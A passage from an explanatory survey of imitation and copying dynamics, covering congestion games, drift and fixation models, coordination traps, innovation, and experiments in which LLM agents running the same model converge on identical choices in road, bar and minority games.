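agents on link e, and every link would have the same latency, n/A. In the ten-agent game, A = 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which gives loads of 8 and 2 and a latency of 8.

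Losing links that would have carried a share s of the agents in this split multiplies the best average latency the population can reach by 1/(1 − s). Link B carries a fifth of the agents, so losing it raises the average from 8 to 10, while losing link A raises it to 40. Losing a link that would carry 1% of agents raises the average by only about 1%. The links most at risk of extinction are therefore usually the ones that matter least, as long as conditions stay the same.

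Ackermann and colleagues define the *Price of Imitation* as the expected average latency when copying stops, divided by the lowest possible average latency. The expectation covers the random start and the agents' later random choices. With ten agents, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all start on A, and the same chance that all start on B. These two cases add about 0.03 to the expected latency of 8, or 0.4%. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which everyone starts on the slow link.

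By their Theorem 10, the Price of Imitation is at most 3 + o(1) if latencies are linear and the best split puts at least a sufficiently large multiple of log n agents on every link. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as the population size n grows.

Before applying the theorem, one has to remove what the paper calls "useless" links, those with x̃ₑ below 1, because the protocol's threshold depends on the steepest link. If the ten-agent game had a third link with a latency of 1,000x, the best split would put less than a hundredth of an agent on it, but the threshold would jump from 4 to 1,000. No move between A and B could gain that much, so agents there would stay wherever they started. Even an agent alone on the new link, with a latency of 1,000, would stay, since moving would save slightly less than 1,000. Removing the link does no harm, because no good arrangement uses it, but in practice somebody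 would first have to know which links are useless.

The factor of 3 comes almost entirely from the threshold, not from extinction. Suppose that in the ten-agent game all links are in use and copying has stopped, but some link has a latency above 24, three times the best. Then another link must have fewer users than in the best split, and an agent moving to it would face a latency below 8 + 4 = 12. The move would cut the agent's latency by more than 12, which exceeds the threshold of 4, so copying can't have stopped. The same argument works for any number of linear links once the useless ones are gone.

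Losing links accounts only for the o(1) term. It can multiply the cost by at most about n/log n, and the proof uses the required load on each link to show that the probability of a loss falls faster than this factor grows.

This part of the proof has a gap for lightly used links. It uses the bound 2^(−Ω(x̃²/n)), which is close to 1 when x̃ is about log n, but the next line treats it as 2^(−Ω(x̃)). The step works if every link carries a fixed share of the population, because x̃²/n then grows in proportion to n. The theorem may well be true for smaller loads too, because lightly used links still gain more agents than they lose. In the journal version, Ackermann and colleagues go further and conjecture that the cost stays within a constant factor of the optimum in singleton games generally.

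### More strategies than agents

If every link must carry at least log n agents in the best split, there can be at most n/log n links. For 1,000 agents, that is about 145 links (using natural logarithms and a constant of one, which is generous). The definition of "useless" also fails when there are more strategies than agents. If 100 agents face 1,000 equally good links, the best fractional split puts a tenth of an agent on each, so all 1,000 links count as useless.

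The main problem in such cases is that most strategies start with no users. The table shows what to expect when 100 agents each choose a link at random.

| Number of links | Expected number of links with no user at the start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 905 |

If 100 agents each choose at random among the million or so paths of the 20-stage route, the chance that at least one of them starts on a particular path is about 1 in 10,000. A skill file that settles 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to run the tests before editing, also has about a million possible versions, and real skill files involve far more choices. Nearly all of these strategies start with no users, and Theorem 9 bounds the chance of losing a strategy only if it already has users.

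How much the population loses depends on how common good strategies are. A hundred independent random choices have a 63% chance of including at least one of the best 1% of strategies, and a 99.4% chance of including one of the best 5%. If thousands of strategies are nearly as good as the best one, agents that copy from the first hundred will do well as long as crowding is mild. If only one in a million works, agents that copy will almost certainly never find it, and the gap between what the population achieves and what it could achieve may be arbitrarily large.

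Even agents who explore can lose strategies when there are many options. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) studies agents who learn from their own payoffs in games where they do better by matching others. For any finite rate of exploration, its theory predicts that a fixed share of strategies will die out as the number of options grows without limit, although more exploration makes extinction much rarer. These games lack the crowding that protects rare links in congestion games, so the result doesn't carry over to congestion games directly.

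All the figures for random starts also assume that agents choose independently. If a hundred agents run the same model and make the same first choice, they have tried only one strategy. If that choice is no better than a random one, their chance of having found one of the best 1% of strategies is 1%.

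## What happens when popularity does not make a strategy worse?

A written procedure, username style or date format works equally well however many agents use it, unlike a road, which slows down as it fills up. Without the crowding that Theorem 9 relied on, even a better strategy can easily die out while it has few users.

### Equal payoffs

Suppose 50 of 100 agents write the day first in dates and 50 write the month first, and neither format works better. In each round, every agent picks one of the 100 at random, possibly itself, and adopts the format that agent used in the previous round. This is proportional copying, which biologists call the Wright–Fisher model when the copies are genes. They call the random changes it produces *drift*. Blythe and McKane's *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* compares it to drawing coloured balls from a bag. Each time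 a ball is drawn, another of the same colour goes into a new bag and the first is returned, until the new bag holds as many balls as the old one.

If n₀ of N agents use a format, each agent picks it with probability n₀/N, so the expected number of users in the next round is again n₀. The expectation never changes, but eventually the actual number must hit 0 or N and stay there. If Π is the chance that it ends at N, then NΠ = n₀, so

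Π = n₀/N.

A strategy's chance of taking over equals its initial share. A format with 30 users out of 100 has a 30% chance of taking over, and one with a single user has a 1% chance.

Let H be the chance that two different agents use different strategies, which is one minus the matching chance. In any round, two agents copy the same agent with probability 1/N, and then they match. Otherwise they copy two different agents, who differed with probability H. So on average

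H(next round) = (1 − 1/N) × H(this round).

With 100 agents, H falls by 1% per round and halves every 69 rounds. For large populations, the average time until only one of two strategies remains is about

−2N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

rounds, where x is the initial share of either one. This follows from an approximation that Blythe and McKane describe, which treats the share as a continuous quantity. An even split among 100 agents lasts about 139 rounds on average, and an even split among 10,000 agents lasts about 13,900.

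Starting with more strategies doesn't delay monoculture by much. If each of the 100 agents starts with its own format, about 37 formats disappear in the first round and only about 16 are left after ten. The last few take much longer to disappear, but the agents still reach a single format after about 200 rounds, only 60 more than when they start with two formats.

In many models the agents update one at a time instead. *Random copying in space* (Blythe, 2011) analyses the Moran model, in which a random agent's strategy replaces that of another random agent. For the same number of updates per agent, diversity then decays twice as fast, because chance determines who switches as well as whom they copy. An even split among 100 agents lasts about 6,900 single updates, or 69 per agent.

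Blythe also considers populations divided into groups whose members mostly copy each other. An agent's strategy can be traced back through the chain of agents it came from. If such a chain typically visits all the groups long before two chains meet, the population as a whole drifts much like an undivided one. The groups can still affect local diversity, so a sample from one group may not represent the whole population well.

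Drift happens only if agents sometimes switch strategies without gaining anything. Under the Imitation Protocol, an agent switches only if it expects to gain, so the two date formats would stay at 50 each forever. So whether harmless variety survives depends on what agents do when two strategies are equally good.

### When one strategy is better

Suppose strategy A's payoff is always r times strategy B's, however many agents use each. Each step of the Moran process selects a role model with probability proportional to its payoff, and a randomly chosen agent adopts the role model's strategy.

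Let j be the number of A users. This number rises when the role model uses A and the other agent uses B, and falls in the opposite case. Both cases require one agent of each kind, so the numbers of users cancel out, and a fall is always 1/r times as likely as a rise. Let φⱼ be the chance that A eventually takes over when it has j users. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that this implies

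φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = (1/r) × (φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁).

A strategy with no users can't take over, so φ₀ = 0. The first user therefore adds φ₁ to the chance of a takeover, the second adds φ₁/r, the third φ₁/r², and so on. With all N users the chance is 1, so

φ₁ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1.

Summing the series gives

φ₁ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^(−N)).

A strategy that has a 10% higher payoff and starts with one user among 100 agents has a 9.1% chance of taking over, so it dies out about 91% of the time. Most of this risk comes at the beginning, when there is a 48% chance that the first change in its number of users is a fall from one to zero. If the strategy starts with j users, the numerator becomes 1 − r^(−j), and its chance of taking over rises to 61% with ten users and 91% with 25.

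A larger population doesn't help a lone user's improvement take over. As N grows, φ₁ approaches 1 − 1/r, so a 10% improvement still dies out 91% of the time among a million agents. Antal and Scheuring find the same pattern for games in which payoffs depend on whom an agent meets. If the newcomer's strategy does better whatever others use, its chance of taking over approaches 1 − d/b, where b is what the newcomer earns against incumbents and d is what incumbents earn against each other. A discovery starts with one user however many agents there are, whereas each strategy in the congestion games started with a share of the population and so had more users when there were more agents.

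Bad strategies are much less likely to take over large populations, though. If a single newcomer's strategy is worse by the same factor of 1.1, it takes over a group of ten agents 6% of the time, not far below the 10% for a neutral strategy. In a group of 100, it takes over about 7 times in a million.

### The Fermi rule

The Moran process loses good strategies so often because its agents are only slightly more likely to copy them. Under the Imitation Protocol, a lone user of a strategy that is always better would never leave it, and with a low enough threshold everyone else would eventually join. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, study a rule that covers the range between these cases. An agent compares its payoff with that of another random agent and copies that agent's strategy with probability

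1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the other agent's payoff minus its own. This is called the *Fermi rule*, after a formula in physics. At β = 0 the agent ignores payoffs and tosses a coin. As β grows, it becomes nearly certain to copy a better strategy and to reject a worse one.

If A always pays g more than B, the number of A users is exp(−βg) times as likely to fall as to rise. The earlier derivation then applies with r = exp(βg), so a lone A user's strategy takes over with probability

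(1 − exp(−βg))/(1 − exp(−βgN)).

| β × payoff gap | Chance of copying the better strategy on seeing it | Chance of copying the worse strategy on seeing it | Chance that one user's better strategy takes over 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.095 | 52% | 48% | 9% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The second row corresponds to the 10% improvement in the Moran process. Agents that judge a procedure from one noisy trial will often misjudge a small difference, which has much the same effect as a low β. The language-model agents in the grid experiment, which seemed to copy with little regard to payoff, might also belong near the top of the table.

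The majority-following formula from De Marzo and colleagues' two-label experiment, ½ [tanh(βm) + 1], equals 1/(1 + exp(−2βm)). This has the same form as the Fermi rule, so those agents responded to a lead in popularity the way Fermi agents respond to a lead in payoff.

### When popularity helps

In a *coordination game*, a strategy does better when others use it too. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and each agent either puts its results in a shared workspace or works alone. Using the workspace earns an agent 4 points if its partner uses it too and 0 otherwise, while working alone earns 3 points whatever the partner does.

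If a share x of the other agents use the workspace, using it earns 4x on average, which beats 3 only if x is above 3/4. Copying therefore pushes the population towards the workspace above this share and away from it below. In Traulsen and Hauert's notation, A users earn a with each other and b with B users, while B users earn c with A users and d with each other. The tipping point is

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d),

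provided that a > c and d > b. Both monocultures are stable, and the initial split decides between them.

Near the tipping point, chance affects which strategy takes over. With 100 agents following the Fermi rule at β = 1, the workspace takes over about 15% of the time if 70 agents use it at the start, 48% if 75 do and 83% if 80 do. From an even split it almost never takes over, so the agents end up working alone and earning 3 each instead of 4. Traulsen and Hauert call the strategy with the larger range of favourable starting points *risk dominant*. Here that strategy is working alone, although it has the lower payoff in a monoculture.

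Once everyone works alone, a single agent that tries the workspace earns nothing and soon switches back. The chance that its strategy spreads to all 100 agents is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. When everyone uses the workspace, a single agent that stops using it has roughly a 1 in 2 million chance of getting everyone else to stop too. Both chances are tiny, but the workspace monoculture is far easier to leave, even though it is the better one.

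The trap weakens if agents pay little attention to payoffs. For β near zero and large populations, Traulsen and Hauert derive a "one-third rule": a lone newcomer with a tipping point below 1/3 is more likely to take over than a neutral strategy, which has a 1/N chance. The workspace's tipping point is 3/4, so a newcomer there is still less likely to take over than a neutral strategy.

Populations settle coordination games quickly. Antal and Scheuring show that in the rare cases where a lone newcomer's strategy takes over a population of size N, the average number of single updates needed grows only as N ln N, compared with N² for neutral strategies.

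Majority-following can produce the same two monocultures without any benefit from agreement, as it did in the two-label experiment.

### When rarity helps

If each strategy does better when it is rare, copying pulls the population back towards a mixture whenever one strategy becomes more common. In the earlier example from Antal and Scheuring, each of two strategies earns 2 against the other and 1 against itself. A strategy with few users gains users about twice as often as it loses them, and this advantage disappears only near an even split.

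Chance can still eliminate it, but only through a long run of losses against this pull. Each extra agent lengthens that run, so the takeover time grows exponentially with N. For 100 agents, it averages more than a billion single updates, compared with 9,900 for neutral strategies.

A new strategy can still die out early. With payoffs of 2 against 1, this happens about half the time when a single agent introduces it. If it survives, the two strategies will probably coexist for longer than anyone could observe.

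When options get worse as more agents choose them, agents tend to keep using all of them, but the population may still lose some of the strategies for choosing between them. *Evolutionary Minority Games* studies players who choose between two options and do well if they pick the less popular one. Each player's strategy is a probability that governs its choice. When finitely many players imitate each other, they end up with the few probabilities that happened to survive the early rounds, although both options may remain in use. The paper therefore adds a small random change whenever a player copies a strategy, which lets the population reach probabilities that nobody was using.

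### Adding innovation

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) combines neutral copying with innovation. In each round, each of N individuals invents a new variant with probability μ and otherwise copies a random individual from the previous round. Copying removes variants while innovation adds them, and the losses and gains eventually balance on average.

The balance can be worked out from the matching chance F. Two agents match only if neither has just innovated, which has a probability of about 1 − 2μ when μ is small. They must also have copied either the same agent, with probability 1/N, or two agents that already matched. So

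F ≈ (1 − 2μ) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F],

and solving for F, leaving out very small terms, gives

F ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nμ).

With 100 agents, F is about 0.83 when each agent innovates once in 1,000 rounds and 0.33 when each innovates once in 100. F depends only on the product Nμ, so one innovation per round across the whole population keeps F at about a third, whether there are a hundred agents or a million. The formula assumes that innovations are as good as the strategies they replace. Worse ones would disappear sooner and add less diversity.

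Three equally popular strategies in a large population would give a matching chance of a third, but neutral copying doesn't produce an even split. With 100 agents and one innovation per round, about eight strategies are in use at a time, most of them rare. In simulations that counted every copy made over many rounds, Bentley and colleagues found a few very popular variants and many obscure ones, even though none was better than the rest. They found similar distributions in American first names, Neolithic pottery motifs and patent citations, and concluded that such choices often have little to do with the merits of the options. De Marzo and colleagues fitted a drift model to the usernames of the agents on the wiki.

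Blythe notes that support for neutral copying of baby names comes mostly from the match between predicted and observed distributions, and argues that such a match doesn't confirm all of a simple model's assumptions. A poor match doesn't prove that some variants are better either, since the cause could be who copies whom. But the neutral model shows that popularity alone is poor evidence of quality.

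### Monoculture without lock-in

When innovation is very rare, a new strategy usually dies out or takes over before the next one appears. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) proves that the population then spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy, though that strategy can change. The share of time it spends with more than one strategy in use shrinks in proportion to the innovation rate.

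This result also makes it easy to calculate how much of the time the population holds each strategy in the long run. For each pair of strategies i and j, the rate at which a population of i users turns into a population of j users is the rate at which a user of i tries j, multiplied by the chance that a lone j user's strategy takes over. The calculation can ignore mixtures of three or more strategies because the population is hardly ever in one.

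If agents using either strategy in the Moran process are equally likely to try the other, a population of 100 uses the strategy with the 10% higher payoff 99.99% of the time in the long run, but a population of ten uses it only 70% of the time.

Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each of which is the best reply when everyone else uses it. When all agents use the same strategy, their payoffs are 1, 2.5 and 4 respectively. Ten agents use the first strategy, which has the lowest payoff, 72% of the time, the second 6% and the third 22%. Fifty agents use the third 92% of the time. If users of the second strategy innovate much less often than users of the others, ten agents use it 87% of the time, so a strategy can persist just because its users seldom try anything else.

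How rare innovation must be for a population to be mostly uniform depends on the game. If payoffs are equal, one strategy is always better, or strategies do better when common, the innovation rate only has to be well below 1/(N ln N) per update for N agents, which is one in 460 for 100 agents. If strategies do better when rare, two can coexist for so long that the rate would have to be below about e^(−N)/√N, which is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 agents, so in practice such populations stay mixed. In *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) likewise derive a critical innovation rate above which the population is mostly a mixture and below which it is mostly uniform.

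A monoculture therefore isn't necessarily locked in. Suppose 100 agents copy neutrally and each innovates once in 10,000 rounds. One of them innovates about once in 100 rounds, and each new strategy has a 1% chance of taking over, so the population changes its strategy about once in 10,000 rounds. Population size cancels out, because twice as many agents innovate twice as often but each innovation is half as likely to take over. The matching chance is 0.98, so the population would look like a monoculture at almost any moment.

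A hundred agents who all work alone in the workspace game would look just as uniform, but at the same innovation rate they would need around 10⁵² rounds to switch to the workspace one newcomer at a time. If they only imitated, they would never switch.

In the table, agents respond to payoffs but sometimes copy a worse strategy. Times are measured in single updates, from when a strategy has one user until it takes over, and include only the cases where it does.

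| Payoffs | Fate of diversity under imitation alone | How the time grows with N | With very rare innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | One strategy remains, and each wins with a chance equal to its initial share | N² | A monoculture that changes at random |
| One strategy always better | One remains, usually the better one if it gets past its first few users | N ln N | Mostly the better monoculture, in large populations |
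| Popularity helps | One remains, and the initial split mostly decides which | N ln N | A monoculture that may last extremely long, even if it is the worse one |
| Rarity helps | Strategies coexist for a very long time once each has enough users | Exponential | A mixture, unless innovation is almost absent |

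## Do AI agents built on the same model spread out when crowding hurts?

The congestion results depend on agents starting out spread across the links and leaving a crowded link a few at a time. Agents running the same model may do neither. They can make the same first choice without seeing each other, and when a link fills up, they may all choose the same link to move to. In most experiments on this, agents learned at most how many others had made each choice, so they had little opportunity to copy any particular agent. Agents do respond when choosing differently from others benefits them, but usually not enough, and in some cases their shared response makes the crowding much worse.

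### Sameness before any copying

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, distinguish two kinds of similarity. *Primary monoculture* is how similar agents' choices are when they have no incentive to match or differ. *Strategic monoculture* is how agents adjust their choices when they do have such an incentive. To separate the two, they asked 16 language models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. In the picking version, any valid answer was accepted. In the coordination version, subjects succeeded only if another subject gave the same answer, and in the divergence version only if the other gave a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per version, in separate calls with no shared memory.

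The agreement rate is the chance that two independent subjects give the same answer, which is the matching chance from earlier.

| Who answers | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models had far more primary monoculture than people, and they adjusted it in the right direction. But copies of one model still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time when they were supposed to differ. Choosing uniformly at random would have done better. An agent that chooses this way from n possible answers matches the other agent with probability 1/n, whatever the other agent does, which is 8% for months, 4% for letters and almost zero for cities.

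The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma 3 27B's answers matched each other 92% of the time in the first two versions and 93% in the third, so the incentive to differ had no visible effect. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 65% in picking to 11% in divergence, the lowest of any model but still nearly three times the human rate.

The models had plenty of answers to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. It fell to 4% when one copy used the list and the other answered the ordinary divergence question, so giving the two copies different procedures reduced agreement more than having both use the list. The models also understood the task. Their written reasoning in the divergence version was mostly about finding an obscure answer, but that only helps if the other copy doesn't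 settle on the same one.

Other changes did less. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped agents differ but made them worse at matching. Even at the highest settings, agents were worse than people at differing. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) similarly reports that models told they face copies of themselves do well in games that reward matching but tend to duplicate each other's choice in games that reward differing.

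### Why identical learners stay identical

Collisions give agents a reason to change their strategies, but identical agents all change in the same way. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) proves this for agents that learn by gradient steps, meaning that they repeatedly shift their strategy slightly in whichever direction raises their expected payoff.

A small game is enough to see how it works. Two agents each choose link A or link B, and both earn 1 if they choose different links and 0 if they choose the same one. Agent 1 chooses A with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, so each expects to earn

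p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Raising p slightly changes this at the rate 1 − 2q, and raising q changes it at the rate 1 − 2p. With a step size of η, the agents therefore update to

p + η(1 − 2q) and q + η(1 − 2p).

If p and q are equal, their updates are equal too, so the agents remain identical. Starting at 0.8 with η = 0.1, both go to 0.74, then to 0.692, and approach 0.5. That is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can do better while the other picks each link with probability 0.5. But they collide half the time, and they could avoid all collisions by each taking a different link.

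This equilibrium is unstable, though. Subtracting one update from the other shows that the gap p − q grows by a factor of 1 + 2η in each step, while p + q moves towards 1. With η = 0.1, the gap grows by 20% per step, so if the agents start at 0.80 and 0.79, after 26 steps one always takes A and the other always takes B. Karuturi and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium a saddle because identical agents move towards it, while agents that differ at all eventually move away.

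They also derive a threshold, δ*, below which differences between the agents' architectures are too small to separate them. In the two-link game, any initial gap is enough if learning never stops, but within T steps the agents separate completely only if they start at least about (1 + 2η)^(−T) apart. For 20 steps with η = 0.1, that is 0.026.

The symmetry argument applies to other games too. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses the fact that two players with the same algorithm and starting point have the same strategy in every round, in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The argument requires exact updates, or the same random events for both agents. If each agent learned from its own randomly drawn choices, their strategies would soon differ.

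Most deployed language-model agents don't update their weights between rounds at all. They choose from a probability distribution that depends on the model and the prompt, so copies with the same prompt share a distribution. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate the best that such agents can do. If N agents choose independently from one distribution over K targets, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

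(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K),

which they reach by choosing uniformly. Two agents with two targets succeed at most half the time, as in the gradient example. Two agents with eight targets can reach 87.5%, but five agents with five targets only 3.8%. *Beyond Training Time, Test-Time Coordination is Essential for Cooperative MARL* (2026) gives the chance that a particular agent collides with someone when N agents choose uniformly among N resources. It rises from a half for two agents towards 63% in large groups.

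Real agents can fall well short of these limits. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect eight balls in ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent reached for it. At temperature zero they never finished, because after each collision both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Naming one Leader and the other Follower didn't help by itself, since the names didn't specify who should take which ball. They succeeded much more often when each agent planned how to divide all the balls and took the share for its role.

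In *DPBench* (2026), five agents grab shared resources at the same moment and can deadlock, each waiting for something another holds. With the default prompt, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs. Asking them to reason about what the others would do reduced this to 5%. Telling them either to randomise their timing or to follow an order based on their number reduced it to zero, but throughput with random timing was less than 40% of that with the fixed order.

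### Fifty agents on two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the congestion theory. Fifty agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, commuted for 60 days on two identical roads. A road with n of N commuters took 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the past five days but not the other agents' choices. Ezaki and colleagues varied what they told all the agents each morning.

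| Morning message | Average share on the busier road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 73% | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded | 63% | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 97% | 95 |
| Independent coin tosses (calculated) | 56% | 61 |

Without a message, the agents oscillated. In one run, 29 of them were on the first road and 21 on the second, so four switches would have balanced the two. Instead, all 29 left the first road, which was slower, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, making the next split 2 to 48. After that, nearly everyone changed roads every day. The Imitation Protocol prevents this overshooting by keeping the probability of switching low.

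With the warning, the agents herded onto one road, and all ten populations were still herding after 100 days. Most agents avoided the emptier road, mostly explaining that other drivers would switch to it. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road took 95 minutes, and any one driver on it could have cut that to 26 by switching alone.

This state is neither a Nash equilibrium nor imitation-stable, so copying would have helped. Under the Imitation Protocol with λ/d = 1/4, about one agent every two days would have moved to the emptier road at first, and more would have followed as its number of users grew. Every prompt also named both roads, so the agents hadn't lost either strategy. On day 31, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times, and at least 96% of agents chose the emptier road that morning. This crowded the other road,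 but trips fell to around 70 minutes within a few days. The populations were therefore locked in only while the message stayed the same.

It is unclear how far this generalises, partly because every prompt told agents to consider how others might react, which may encourage this kind of second-guessing. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash less likely to choose the emptier road, but it added only three to five minutes to their trips, and none of their populations froze. More reasoning doesn't reliably help if all the agents reach the same conclusion. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its average trip under the warning from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, froze in all ten runs, including the five without the warning.

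Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged 62 minutes both with travel times and with the warning, about what coin tosses would give. GPT groups of that size averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the warning. Some people consistently took the road that had been less crowded and others consistently avoided it, rather than everyone choosing randomly. A person's tendency in the first half of the game predicted their tendency in the second half well (correlation 0.73 or 0.81, depending on the message). Among 100 GPT agents that got the warning, 98 took the emptier road on fewer than a tenth of the days.

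In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. Groups of agents could do better when they didn't all get the same message. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 65 minutes when five agents got a warning and the rest got travel times. Trips took longer on average when all 20 got the warning or all 20 got travel times.

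### Other crowding games

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equal routes for 40 rounds. Each route averaged about nine users over a whole game, but single rounds were sometimes split 17 to 1. When agents saw their full chat history, the emptier route had only about 15% of them in a typical round. A short summary of past rounds raised this to about 40%, which is no better than the 41% that coin tosses would give. In a second network, the equilibrium was for everyone to take the same route, and with the best format an average of 17.7 out of 18 agents did. People in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8.

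In the El Farol bar game, players benefit from going out only if few enough others go. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of four agents sharing a resource with room for two. If each agent decided by tossing a coin, the group would overload the resource in 31% of rounds on average. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and groups of larger ones in 73%. Mori and Johnson note that the runs also differed in the personalities and randomisation they gave the agents, so model size may not explain the gap.

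They attribute the overloads to agents moving in step, but the overloads could also happen if the agents only shared a strong tendency to go. Four agents that each went 74% of the time, independently of one another, would overload the resource as often as the larger models did. In groups of three agents with the same personality prompt, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Yet in 89% of rounds, optimists overloaded a resource that had room for one agent, apparently because each of them nearly always went.

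Agents that can talk to each other may do somewhat better. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let 20 agents move around a simulated space and form groups. The agents didn't fully solve the problem, and both the crowding limit and social motives affected whether they went to the bar.

A better model might be expected to help its user avoid the crowd. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked what happens when others have it too, using the Minority Game, in which the less popular of two sides wins. Suppose that 75 weaker agents each choose side A with probability 0.6, and 25 stronger agents notice this and choose B with probability 0.8. On average the weaker agents put 15 more on A than on B, and the stronger ones put 15 more on B than on A, so the sides are balanced. With fewer strong agents,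 B is usually the smaller side and they win. With more, they become the crowd they were trying to avoid. In general the balance comes at a share of

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1),

where ½ + ε is the probability that a weaker agent follows the lean (0.6 here) and q is the probability that a stronger agent goes against it (0.8).

In a pilot with 11 agents, a single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small, noisy advantage over agents running the cheaper Flash-Lite. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six the Pro agents did worse than the others. Chong and colleagues caution that the Pro agents may not have been taking other agents into account at all, since a shared rule that ignored them would produce the same reversal. Giving each agent a private random number each round didn't restore the advantage, because few of the agents' choices followed the number.

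Anthropic saw a similar failure outside these simplified games. Agents were managing jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. Each set up programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Convergence without any reward

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds. The agents had no topic or goal and, unlike in the games above, no reward depended on their choices. Across five models and 15 runs, the agents kept adding new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from where it had started. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely.

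Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including mixed model families, larger groups, different personas and occasional outside prompts. None reliably broadened the conversations. Raising the temperature to its maximum increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold but reduced its range of meanings. Training a model to produce diverse output made separate runs differ more, but largely because each run degenerated into different nonsense. Most of the conditions had only three runs per model, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. "Collapse" is a strong word for some of the results, because the conversations covered little ground from early on and their breadth within each stretch of text fell only slightly after that.

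The result most relevant to copying comes from a single-agent control. A model that only continued its own text levelled off in much the same way as the groups did, so the levelling off didn't require agents to influence each other.

### Telling sameness from copying

A high matching chance is therefore weak evidence that agents copied each other. Copies of one model agreed 58% of the time on Ballestero and colleagues' picking questions without any contact. The neutral copying model gives the same matching chance for a population with about one innovation every three rounds, so an observer who saw only the final answers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

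The obvious control is a set of agents with the same model, prompt and information that cannot see one another. How much more the agents that can see each other converge than this group is a better measure of copying. Both groups need the same information because it can cause convergence by itself, as it did when the drivers who got the warning crowded onto one road without seeing anyone else's choice. Without this control, the cause of convergence can remain unclear. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose ray tracers (programs that simulate light to draw images) or compilers that can compile themselves. Anthropic treats this as an example of agents acting alike by default, but the agents could communicate, so some may have taken the idea from others.

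Comparing separate groups also helps distinguish copying from a preference built into the model. Groups should settle on different strategies if copying spreads whatever happened to come first, but on the same one if the model's preference drives the choice. This test can miss some copying, since agents may copy each other towards an option that their model already favours. A more direct test is to show some groups an arbitrary strategy that isolated agents almost never choose, and see whether it spreads.

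Similarity between agents can also make copying look weaker than it is. If agents all begin with the same choice, as they nearly always did in the grid experiment, copying has no diversity to remove, so a study that measures only the fall in diversity will show no effect. Giving agents different starting points solves this, but agents on the same model may still react alike to what they see afterwards, so the comparison with isolated agents is still needed.

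## Does seeing peers' successes narrow what AI agents try?

Copying saves effort, but if everyone copies, nobody finds anything new. Anthropologists and biologists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, and three studies from 2026 tested AI agents on it or something close to it. Agents that could see each other's results tended to settle on a few options early. In the one study that also ran agents that could not see their peers, the agents that could see each other rarely did better than those that could not.

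### Why copying may not help the group

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, each with a different correct behaviour. A snerdwump gains b if it behaves correctly and loses b if it doesn't. In each generation, with probability u, a disturbance leaves the environment equally likely to be in either state. Individual learners give up bc to find out the current state, so their net benefit is b(1 − c). Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation and, in the simplest version, give up nothing to do so.

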